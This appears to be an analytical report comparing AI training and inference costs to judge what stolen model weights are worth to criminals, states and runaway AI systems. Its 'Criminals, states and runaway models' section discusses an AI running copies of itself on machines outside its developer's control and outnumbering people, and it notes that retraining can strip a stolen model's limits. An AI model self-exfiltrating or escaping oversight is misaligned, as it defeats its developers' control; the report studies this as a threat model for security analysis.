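# Training cost, running cost and the value of stolen AI model weights to a rogue actor

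## The argument about stolen weights and the terms it needs

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and then uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to develop it.

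Theft of the weights would hurt the developer. It could also weaken a common reason for optimism about AI, which is that law-abiding companies and governments own most of the world's AI computing power and should therefore be able to outmatch anyone acting outside the law. That lead may matter less than it appears to if a thief can skip training, the most expensive step.

### Weights, training and inference

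Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection. The term "parameters" also includes other learned numbers called biases, but in discussions of theft "weights" usually means all of them. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. Many designs use only a small part of these, called the active parameters, to process a given piece of text. The number of active parameters determines how much computation the model needs, while the total number determines how much memory it takes up.

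Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a study of how to secure model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) gives an average of four tokens for every three words.

Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the network processes a vast amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network's predictions are wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A "training run" here means all of these stages. A training run uses only part of a developer's R&D compute, which is the computation used for experiments, data generation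 and training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that many cost estimates leave out the trial runs that led to the final one.

Inference is the use of the finished model after training, when the weights no longer change. In this report, a copy is one running instance working on one stream of tasks. The holder of a single stolen file can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

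Both kinds of computation are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to complete such a run. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity.

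A model's performance can depend on spending on inference as well as training. Bengio and colleagues describe a shift since early 2025 towards improving results by letting a model work longer on each task, known as inference scaling. If a model needs inference scaling to achieve its best results, a thief avoids the cost of training it but pays more to run it at that level.

Memory is the other constraint, and quantization is the standard way to ease it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up two terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the weights takes 25 of them, and inference needs additional working memory. Quantization rounds each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values instead of 65,536, but the model takes up half a terabyte and loads on seven H100s. The rounding reduces accuracy, usually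 only a little at 8 bits and more as the number of bits falls, though the memory saved can be well worth the loss for someone short of hardware.

### Costly to make and cheap to copy

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and a sunk cost is money that cannot be recovered. Training is a fixed cost because the bill is the same whether the model answers one question or a trillion. Once the run is over, the cost is also sunk. The developer can resell the chips or put them to other work, but it cannot recover the months of computation.

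Information goods such as software and films usually have large fixed costs and marginal costs near zero, as the economist Varian observed in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*. This combination is rare among physical products. A seller of such a good has to charge more than the marginal cost to recover the fixed cost, but a pirate has no fixed cost to recover.

Vipra and Korinek find much the same cost structure in AI models, with a large fixed cost for training, a much smaller fixed cost for each customised version, and a low variable cost for operation. But a model has two marginal costs that are easy to confuse. Making another copy of the file costs almost nothing, while generating another answer requires paying for chip time and electricity.

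Varian describes hardware and software as complements, goods whose value depends on using them together, since hardware is useless without software. Weights and chips are complements too, and theft supplies only the weights. This makes stolen weights different from a pirated film, which will play on any laptop. The weights should therefore be worth most to somebody who already has many chips but no good model to run on them.

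Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner has nothing to take back. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta still had them, and so did everyone who had downloaded them.

### Why legitimate actors might stay ahead

In this report, legitimate actors are the developers, cloud companies and governments that lawfully hold AI computing power. A rogue actor is anyone, or any uncontrolled AI system, that runs a model without its developer's permission or limits. Rogue actors have at least one advantage over legitimate actors, which the essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes. The people and organisations that operate a defensive AI are legally responsible for what it does, so it has to stay within the law, while an adversarial AI can spread to other people's servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it. Safety practices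 add to the legitimate actors' disadvantage, because a careful developer tests and monitors a system before relying on it, and a rogue actor can skip these steps.

However, the same essay lists resources that a defender may have lawful access to and an attacker may not: money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. It gives no figures for any of them and leaves the overall balance uncertain. Computing power is a natural addition to the list, and it can be counted. The optimistic claim is that legal and safety limits do handicap legitimate actors, but their lead in computing power is large enough to make up for it. If, to use invented numbers, those limits made each legitimate chip only a fifth as useful as a rogue one, but legitimate actors had a hundred times as many chips, they would still be ahead by a factor of twenty.

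*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a more abstract version. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. If so, whoever starts with most of the resources can expect to keep most of the influence. ("Strategy-stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't refer to stolen files.) Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may be unable to copy a complex strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano made the assumption for the sake of argument and listed ways it could fail.

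Stolen weights raise a different problem. The assumption is about groups of similar size, and the optimist measures size in chips. But two groups with the same chips are not the same size in any useful sense if one runs a much better model.

### The reply in four premises

The case that theft undermines the optimistic claim needs four things to be true:

1. Running a trained model costs far less than training it.
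2. A copy of the weights contains most of what the training bought.
3. A thief can afford to run the copy on a scale that matters.
4. The copy stays better, for long enough, than what the thief could have had anyway.

These premises are supposed to show that theft cancels much of the legitimate lead. Theft cancels the advantage that legitimate actors get from being able to afford enormous training runs, but not the advantage they get from being able to run far more copies, because it gives the thief no additional chips. How much of the lead is lost therefore depends on how much each advantage contributed to it.

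Few dispute that training a model costs far more than running it to produce a single answer. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. These 2024 figures are long out of date, but at those prices GPT-4's training cost would have paid for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. The total cost of useful work is harder to estimate. Vipra and Korinek note that one inference is cheap but that a business may need millions a day, and that an employer needs to know how many it takes to replace a worker and what they cost in total. A thief who wants work done has to make the same calculation.

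A RAND study provides the strongest support for the claim about what a copy contains. Reproducing a model independently requires the chips, the data and the training methods, while a thief using a stolen one needs inference hardware and knowledge of the architecture (the layout of the network), which they might be able to infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, adds in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the developer can no longer monitor a copy on somebody else's machines, and that further training can remove the model's built-in limits.

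But "what the training bought" could mean the finished model or the knowledge of how to make one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described quick overview, Banerjee argues that weights reveal the architecture and not much else about the developer's methods. A model trained on its developer's internal documents might be an exception, since it could repeat what was in them, though a commenter on the post doubted that current models have such material in their training data. On Banerjee's view, the thief mostly gets this model and no particular help with the next one, which matters little to somebody who wants to use a model now but a lot to a country trying to build an AI industry.

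Even if running a model costs far less than training it, a thief may not be able to afford to run the copy, since a thousandth of a very large sum can still be more than a small group has. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by offering a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. That seems right, but few of the worrying uses of a stolen model involve competing for customers, so whether a thief can afford to run the copy usually depends on the scale its own purpose requires.

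The premise about time may be the easiest of the four to challenge. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that in large language models, the main area of competition, no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Instead of stealing weights, a rogue actor can download open-weight models, which some developers publish for free. It can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and doesn't require the stronger model's weights. Banerjee reasons that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best, the best weights are not worth much more than the free ones.

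Nevo gives two answers to the worry that a stolen model soon goes out of date. In a contest between countries, theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. And for someone who wants to do one terrible thing with a model, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later. The second answer works if the worry is about the developer's progress, but not if an open-weight model could already have done the same terrible thing, because then the theft changed nothing. The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief could have had anyway, which for this kind of misuse means whether the model crosses some threshold of danger that open-weight models have not yet reached.

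### Criminals, states and runaway models

The four premises can hold for one rogue actor and fail for another, so it helps to keep three kinds apart.

A criminal group may need to run only a few copies of a model. Modest hardware could be enough to run a fraud or prepare a single attack, and the cost would fall further if the model gives good results when quantized. But open-weight models may serve a fraudster nearly as well as stolen ones. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that low-capability groups would obtain frontier weights by themselves, although they could use weights that somebody else had released.

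A state can usually get the chips. It may also have capable models of its own, in which case a copy of a product already on sale adds little. An unreleased model could add more. Banerjee imagines a future system, used internally at OpenAI, that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, without selling anything to the public or keeping the copy for very long.

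The remaining case is an AI system that gets a copy of itself running on machines its developer does not control. There is little doubt about what the copy contains, since it is the same model. A weaker open-weight model is no substitute for a system that aims to keep operating with its own goals, so the copy can be worth having even when better models exist. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that the danger does not depend on such systems being much more intelligent than people, because AIs of roughly human ability could still come to outnumber humans and command more resources. But a runaway model starts out owning no hardware, and it would need enough to run the very large number of copies required to outnumber people.

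## The cost of a training run compared with the cost of an answer

The argument about theft begins with the premise that running a trained model costs far less than training it. How much less depends on whether one compares the training run with a single answer, a copy working for a year, or a service with many users.

### Counting operations

To process a token, a model multiplies each active weight by a number derived from the text so far and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N active weights performs about 2 × N FLOP per token. A token in the user's question takes roughly as much computation as a token in the model's answer.

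Training begins with the same step. The network predicts the next token, which takes 2 × N FLOP, and the training algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the prediction, because each layer needs two calculations of that size, one for the correction to its own weights and one for the error to carry back to the layer before it. The total is 6 × N FLOP per token, or 6 × N × D for a model trained on D tokens. Dividing by the cost of generating one token gives

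(6 × N × D) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D

Training a model on ten trillion tokens takes as much computation as using it to generate thirty trillion, whether the model is large or small.

The formula is a decent approximation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives fuller counts of the training computation per token for four models. For LLaMA-405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the paper's count is 2,448 billion FLOP and 6 × N gives 2,430 billion. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures are 250 billion and 222 billion. The formula's largest error among the four models is about 19%.

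### What the formula leaves out

The main omission on the training side is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at each task. Each token takes 2 × N FLOP to generate. If the developer then trains on it, that takes another 6 × N, and the total equals the computation for four tokens of ordinary output. D counts only the pre-training text, so 3 × D is too low for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

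Long contexts have the opposite effect. The context is all the text a model takes into account when it produces the next token. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, does more work as the context grows, and the 2 × N formula leaves this work out. At a few thousand tokens the omission makes little difference, but at a million, attention can take more computation than the rest of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that with a million tokens of context, the V4-Pro model needs only 27% as much computation per token as the earlier V3.2. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs at least 98 billion FLOP per token, which implies that V3.2 needs more than 360 billion. That is more than three times what the formula gives for V3.2, which has fewer active parameters than V4-Pro.

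The formula also counts operations, not chip time, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. In training, the text already exists, so a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In generation, each token depends on those before it, so a single stream produces tokens one at a time and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Operators reduce the waiting by running many streams together, so that the streams share each fetch of the weights. But each stream also has its own stored results from earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, which can't be shared. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of about 70 kilobytes per token of context for DeepSeek-V3 and more than seven times that for LLaMA-405B.

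Reinforcement learning has the same inefficiency because much of it consists of generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The article's appendix instead uses 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, which suggests that outsiders know little about this part of the cost.

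### DeepSeek-V3 in operations

DeepSeek has published the figures needed to make this comparison for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the training run and 74 billion FLOP for each generated token, so the run took as much computation as generating about 44 trillion tokens.

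A separate estimate supports DeepSeek's figure for the size of the run. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mostly because the paper assumes cheaper computation. Dollar figures for training runs often differ for this reason, even when nobody disputes the amount of computing.

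The ratio is so high partly because of DeepSeek-V3's design. The Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. A conventional model with 37 billion parameters, all of them active, would get 740 billion tokens under that rule, and training it would take only as much compute as generating 2.2 trillion tokens. As *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* points out, applying the rule to all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to what DeepSeek used. The design, called mixture of experts, lets a model learn from enough text for a very large network and then run with the compute of a much smaller one. DeepSeek chose it to save money, but anyone else who runs the weights gets the same saving.

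### The same comparison in money

DeepSeek puts the cost of the training run at $5.576 million. The run used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took only 5,000. The $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments.

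In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, which costs $87,072 a day at $2 per chip-hour. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens over that period.

If the whole running cost is assigned to output tokens, they cost about 52 cents per million. The price of the training run would then pay for 10.8 trillion output tokens, about a quarter of the 44 trillion that the formula gives. Both cost estimates use the same chip at the same hourly price, so the chip price cannot explain the gap.

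Part of the explanation is that reading the prompts also uses chip time. A server could read about 73,700 tokens a second or write about 14,800. At these speeds, the day's tokens would need about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, which together match the reported average. (*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English translation of the disclosure, gives the speeds for a single chip, but the totals match only if they are for a server of eight.) Reading therefore used about 42% of the chip time, even though DeepSeek could take 56% of the input tokens from a cache of text it had already processed.

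The rest of the gap arises because chips are less efficient at writing. At 14,800 tokens a second per server, and counting 2 × N operations for each token, each chip performed about 137 trillion useful operations a second. In training, the same kind of chip averaged about 327 trillion. Chips reading prompts managed around 300 trillion on uncached tokens, since a prompt, like training text, already exists in full. Writing a token therefore took about 2.4 times as much chip time as the same number of operations took in training. Multiplied by the cost of reading, this accounts for the whole difference between 44 trillion and 10.8 trillion.

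DeepSeek had an interest in reporting low costs, but an outside estimate is in the same range. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a large cloud company that owns its H100s can run R1 for 44 cents per million output tokens, at 45 tokens a second for each user. At 71 tokens a second the cost rises to $1.16, because each chip can serve fewer users at that speed. At the higher cost, the money DeepSeek spent on training would pay for fewer than five trillion tokens. On Nvidia's newer B300 chips, output at 45 tokens a second costs only 10 cents per million tokens, so the same money would pay for 56 trillion, although the B300 would have made the training cheaper too.

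### An answer, a copy and a user base

At DeepSeek's costs, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs about a twentieth of a cent, and the training run cost as much as 10.8 billion such answers. Even if a reasoning model writes 50,000 tokens per answer, each answer costs less than three cents, and the training run cost as much as about 215 million of them.

The yearly cost of running a copy without a break also depends on its speed. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, each stream of output ran at 20 to 22 tokens a second. At 21 tokens a second, a copy writes about 660 million tokens a year, which costs roughly $340.

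| What the V3 training run is equal to | Counted in FLOP | Counted in money |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 44 trillion | 10.8 trillion |
| Years of one copy working | 67,000 | 16,000 |
| Days of serving all DeepSeek's users | 264 | 64 |

The FLOP column counts only the tokens the models generated. Counting the input tokens they processed as well reduces the 264 days to 102.

Only an operator with many streams could run a copy for $340 a year. At DeepSeek's speeds, a single server served about 700 streams at once, but someone who wants just one copy can't split the hardware cost. Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000 that can run the complete V3 model at nearly 20 tokens a second. The training run cost 560 times as much. For a single copy, the gap between the training cost and the running cost is therefore closer to three orders of magnitude than to four, which still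 leaves a thief with modest aims a very large saving.

Serving a whole user base, however, can cost more than training the model. DeepSeek's service generated about 93,000 streams at a time on average, which adds up to 16,000 copy-years in 64 days. At that rate, a year of serving would have cost $32 million, nearly six times as much as the training run. The service needed an average of 1,814 chips, almost as many as the 2,048 in the training cluster.

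So the first premise is true for some uses of a stolen model and false for others. A group that runs a hundred copies of a model like V3, even at several times DeepSeek's cost per copy, pays a tiny fraction of what the developer paid for training. But running 16,000 copies around the clock would cost as much each year as the training run did. A rogue actor that wants enough copies to rival a large workforce still saves the cost of training, but that saving is small compared with what it has to spend on running them.

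### Models from 2026

Developers now train on more text than was used for DeepSeek-V3, which is two years old. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The phone maker Xiaomi used 27 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Equivalent output tokens |
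|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 44 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 99 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 81 trillion |

The ratio has roughly doubled since V3. V4-Flash shows this most clearly. Its pre-training was equivalent to generating more than twice as many output tokens as V3's, even though it took less computation. But both V4 models can handle contexts of a million tokens, and generating a token at that length takes more computation than 2 × N, so the last column overstates the ratio for very long tasks.

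Converting these FLOP counts into dollars requires assumptions that can change the estimate more than fourfold. Denain and Wu divide a run's FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieves, then multiply the resulting chip time by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Their figures for the H800 at 16-bit precision give an estimated cost of $4 million to $18 million for V3. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million is near the bottom of that range. The same method gives $12 million to $54 million for the pre-training of V4-Pro, if DeepSeek used similar chips.

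Among 2026 developers, Xiaomi comes closest to showing both the cost of a training run and the cost of an answer. In September 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads its AI team, published the progress of two reinforcement learning runs for the new MiMo-V2.6 models. Together the runs cost about $31,000 an hour, according to *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Xiaomi was then selling output from the earlier MiMo-V2.5 at 2 yuan (about 28 cents) per million tokens. At that price, an hour of the two runs cost as much as roughly 100 billion output tokens, which one copy of the model would take about 150 years to write at the speed of DeepSeek's service.

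This calculation is less complete than the one for V3, because the hourly rate can't give a total without the length of the runs, and the price is for an earlier model. Price is also a poor guide to cost. For example, DeepSeek's list price for R1 output was $2.19 per million tokens, about four times the cost of serving it.

The Xiaomi figure still shows how much spending on reinforcement learning has grown. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 cost about $10,000. Xiaomi's two runs would cost that much in 20 minutes, and more than the entire V3 run in seven and a half days. Some of that money pays for work other than running the model. 虎嗅网 reports that for an earlier MiMo model, Xiaomi built more than 100,000 programming tasks with checkable answers and could run over 10,000 isolated test environments at once. For models developed this way, 3 × D gives only a lower bound on the computation that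 went into the weights, and a thief saves more than the formula implies.

### The largest training runs

The biggest runs are far larger than any in the table. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 150 times the DeepSeek-V3 run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025.

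Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so developers have probably trained larger models since. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

These estimates are much less certain than the one for V3, because the companies with the largest models rarely publish the size of the model (N) or of its training data (D). When both are available, Epoch AI can calculate the training computation from them. For some other models, it uses benchmark scores to estimate how much computation a model that good would have needed. This method gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI rates both estimates as low-precision. The method can also overestimate the computation when a developer has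 found a more efficient way to train.

The cost in dollars adds further uncertainty. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of inflation-adjusted dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs for the models it released, including GPT-4.5. If they are right, none of those runs cost more than that.

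Denain and Wu's method gives a higher estimate for Grok 4, from $600 million to $2.8 billion, partly because it uses rental prices, which include a cloud company's profit. The estimates in Poleg's chart instead spread the cost of the hardware over its useful life and add energy. As a rough check, Denain and Wu's method gives $43 million to $200 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said cost a few tens of millions. As with V3, the true figure seems to be near the low end of the range or below it. A few hundred million dollars is therefore a reasonable guess for Grok 4, though it could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the largest runs of late 2026 may well cost more.

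Estimates also differ in whether they count salaries. 虎嗅网 reports that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, and energy for 2% to 6%, in four older models that Epoch studied in 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. An estimate that covers only chips and electricity could therefore miss almost half the development cost.

Errors of this size matter less for the comparison with inference than they might seem to. If Grok 4 had 100 billion active parameters, training it would have taken as much compute as generating 2,500 trillion output tokens. If it had a trillion, the figure would be 250 trillion. Both parameter counts are hypothetical, chosen to span the plausible range. Even the lower result is more than five times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, and allowing for the inefficiency of text generation would still leave tens of trillions of tokens. An error of a few times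 in either direction would still leave a single copy far from matching the cost of training, but it could easily change how long a whole user base takes to match it.

A training run takes time as well as money, and someone who steals the finished weights avoids both. DeepSeek finished pre-training V3 in less than two months. Epoch AI finds that training time for the leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and expects it to level off at around nine months, perhaps in 2027. Beyond nine months, a developer would do better to start a run later, with faster chips and better algorithms, than to keep an old one going.

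## What AI companies spend on training and on serving users

Running one copy of a model for a year costs hundreds or thousands of times less than training the model. But AI companies run so many copies that serving users costs them almost as much as training and research. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the larger of these two costs has probably been no more than about three times the smaller in recent years.

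### How companies divide their computing

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference here means serving users, and running a model to generate training data counts as R&D.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that R&D took about $5 billion of the 2024 total, leaving a little under $2 billion for inference. An even split of the 2025 total would be about $8 billion for each. These totals probably exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate for those chips is a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them all as inference would raise inference's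 share in 2025 from 50% to 60%.

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The news site The Information reported the $4.1 billion as spending on training. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. It treats those direct costs as inference compute. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

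The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its IPO, gives a firmer total but only a rough split. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that R&D took most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. An amended filing extended the accounts to the end of September, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the interim statements are unaudited. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts nine-month compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, but does not separate training from serving.

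The filing can also be used to check the total for 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 69 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter of that year. Its revenue that quarter was about $2 billion, so it spent about $3 billion on infrastructure. Adding the $4.4 billion for the first nine months gives a little over $7 billion for the year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion. This supports the total but doesn't confirm how Anthropic divided it.

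Epoch AI has similar figures for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
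| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | more than half |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

### Why the two bills tend to converge

A developer can reach a given level of quality either by training a small model on a great deal of text, which makes each answer cheap, or by spending less on training and letting the model work longer on each question, which makes each answer expensive. Villalobos and Atkinson analysed this trade-off for Epoch AI in 2023. Erdil, also for Epoch AI, concluded in 2024 that a developer that can trade freely between training and inference should spend similar amounts on each.

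Training a model takes 6 × N × D operations and generating each output token takes 2 × N, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Halving N therefore halves the computation needed for each answer. But a smaller model learns less from the same text, so it needs more text to become as good. If it needs four times as much text, training takes ½ × 4 = 2 times as much computation, and the developer spends twice as much on training and half as much on serving users.

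Whether that trade saves money depends on how much the company was already spending on training and on serving users, and the total is lowest when the two costs are equal. If training costs $100 million and serving users over the model's lifetime costs $900 million, the total is $1 billion. At the same rate of exchange, tripling the training cost to $300 million cuts the serving cost to $300 million, and the total falls to $600 million. Tripling the training cost again, to $900 million, cuts the serving cost to $100 million and brings the total back to $1 billion.

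More generally, let T be the training bill and S the serving bill, and suppose that spending 1% more on training cuts the serving bill by r%. The extra training costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × r × S. It is worth paying for as long as r × S is larger than T, so the developer should stop when

T = r × S

In the example, r is 1, so the two bills are equal. If the half-sized model needed eight times as much text, the developer would have to quadruple its training bill to halve its serving bill. Then r would be 0.5, and the best training bill would be half the serving bill.

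The number of users does not appear in this formula, but it affects both training and serving costs. If the developer that spends $300 million on each gets four times as many users, serving them with the same model costs $1.2 billion. It would do better to train a new model for $600 million and serve everyone for another $600 million. A growing user base therefore justifies spending more on training, which limits the rise in serving costs.

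DeepSeek's yearly bill for serving users was several times what it spent on training V3, and the company has moved toward smaller models trained on more text. Its later V4-Flash has about a third of V3's active parameters and more than twice as much training text.

Developers can trade training costs against serving costs only within limits. A small enough model can't match a large one however much text it learns from, so r falls as the developer keeps shrinking the model. A developer with few users should in theory spend little on training and accept a higher cost per answer. But extra work on each question can only partly make up for less training, and the developer needs a decent model before it can attract users at all. It therefore has to spend a minimum amount on training, even if it spends almost nothing on serving. That would explain why R&D takes such a large share at Z.ai.

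Growth also raises R&D's share of spending in any single year, because a developer pays to develop a model before anyone uses it. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. At those rates, a company whose R&D spending each year equals its inference spending the next year would spend three or four times as much on R&D as on inference in any single year. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which is large compared with its inference spending that year but less than the roughly $8 billion it spent on inference in 2025.

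Still, the data are a weak test of the theory. Anthropic seems to have moved away from an even split. Inference fell from about 40% of its compute spending in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. Inference cost about 60% of revenue in 2025 and less than 20% in early 2026, leaving far more for R&D. How much a company can spend on R&D also depends on how much investors will advance, which has nothing to do with the trade-off. In 2025, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of revenue left after paying for inference, less than half of what it spent on R&D compute. OpenAI's even split that year may be partly due to the trade-off and partly due to chance.

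### The final run and the research behind it

The theory also concerns the cost of training a particular model, whereas R&D compute includes experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went to the final training runs of released models.

| Company and period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
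|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D spending from the listing documents and matched it to models released one quarter later, since the money goes out some months before a release. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training computation. (Epoch AI's two analyses give MiniMax almost the same R&D figure for nine months as for twelve, so one of them may have the period wrong.)

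These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the calculation still includes the research that went into them. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

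OpenAI's inference in 2024 cost three to four times as much as its final training runs. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference in nine months, slightly more than its final runs cost over a year. Z.ai spent $9 million in six months, so a year of inference at that rate would have cost about two-thirds as much as its final runs. The periods don't match exactly and the estimates have wide margins of error, but the two costs are within a factor of four of each other at all three companies, and Z.ai is no longer the outlier it was in the comparison with all R&D. This supports the trade-off better than that comparison did, though three companies are too few to settle it.

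### Two costs of replacing a model

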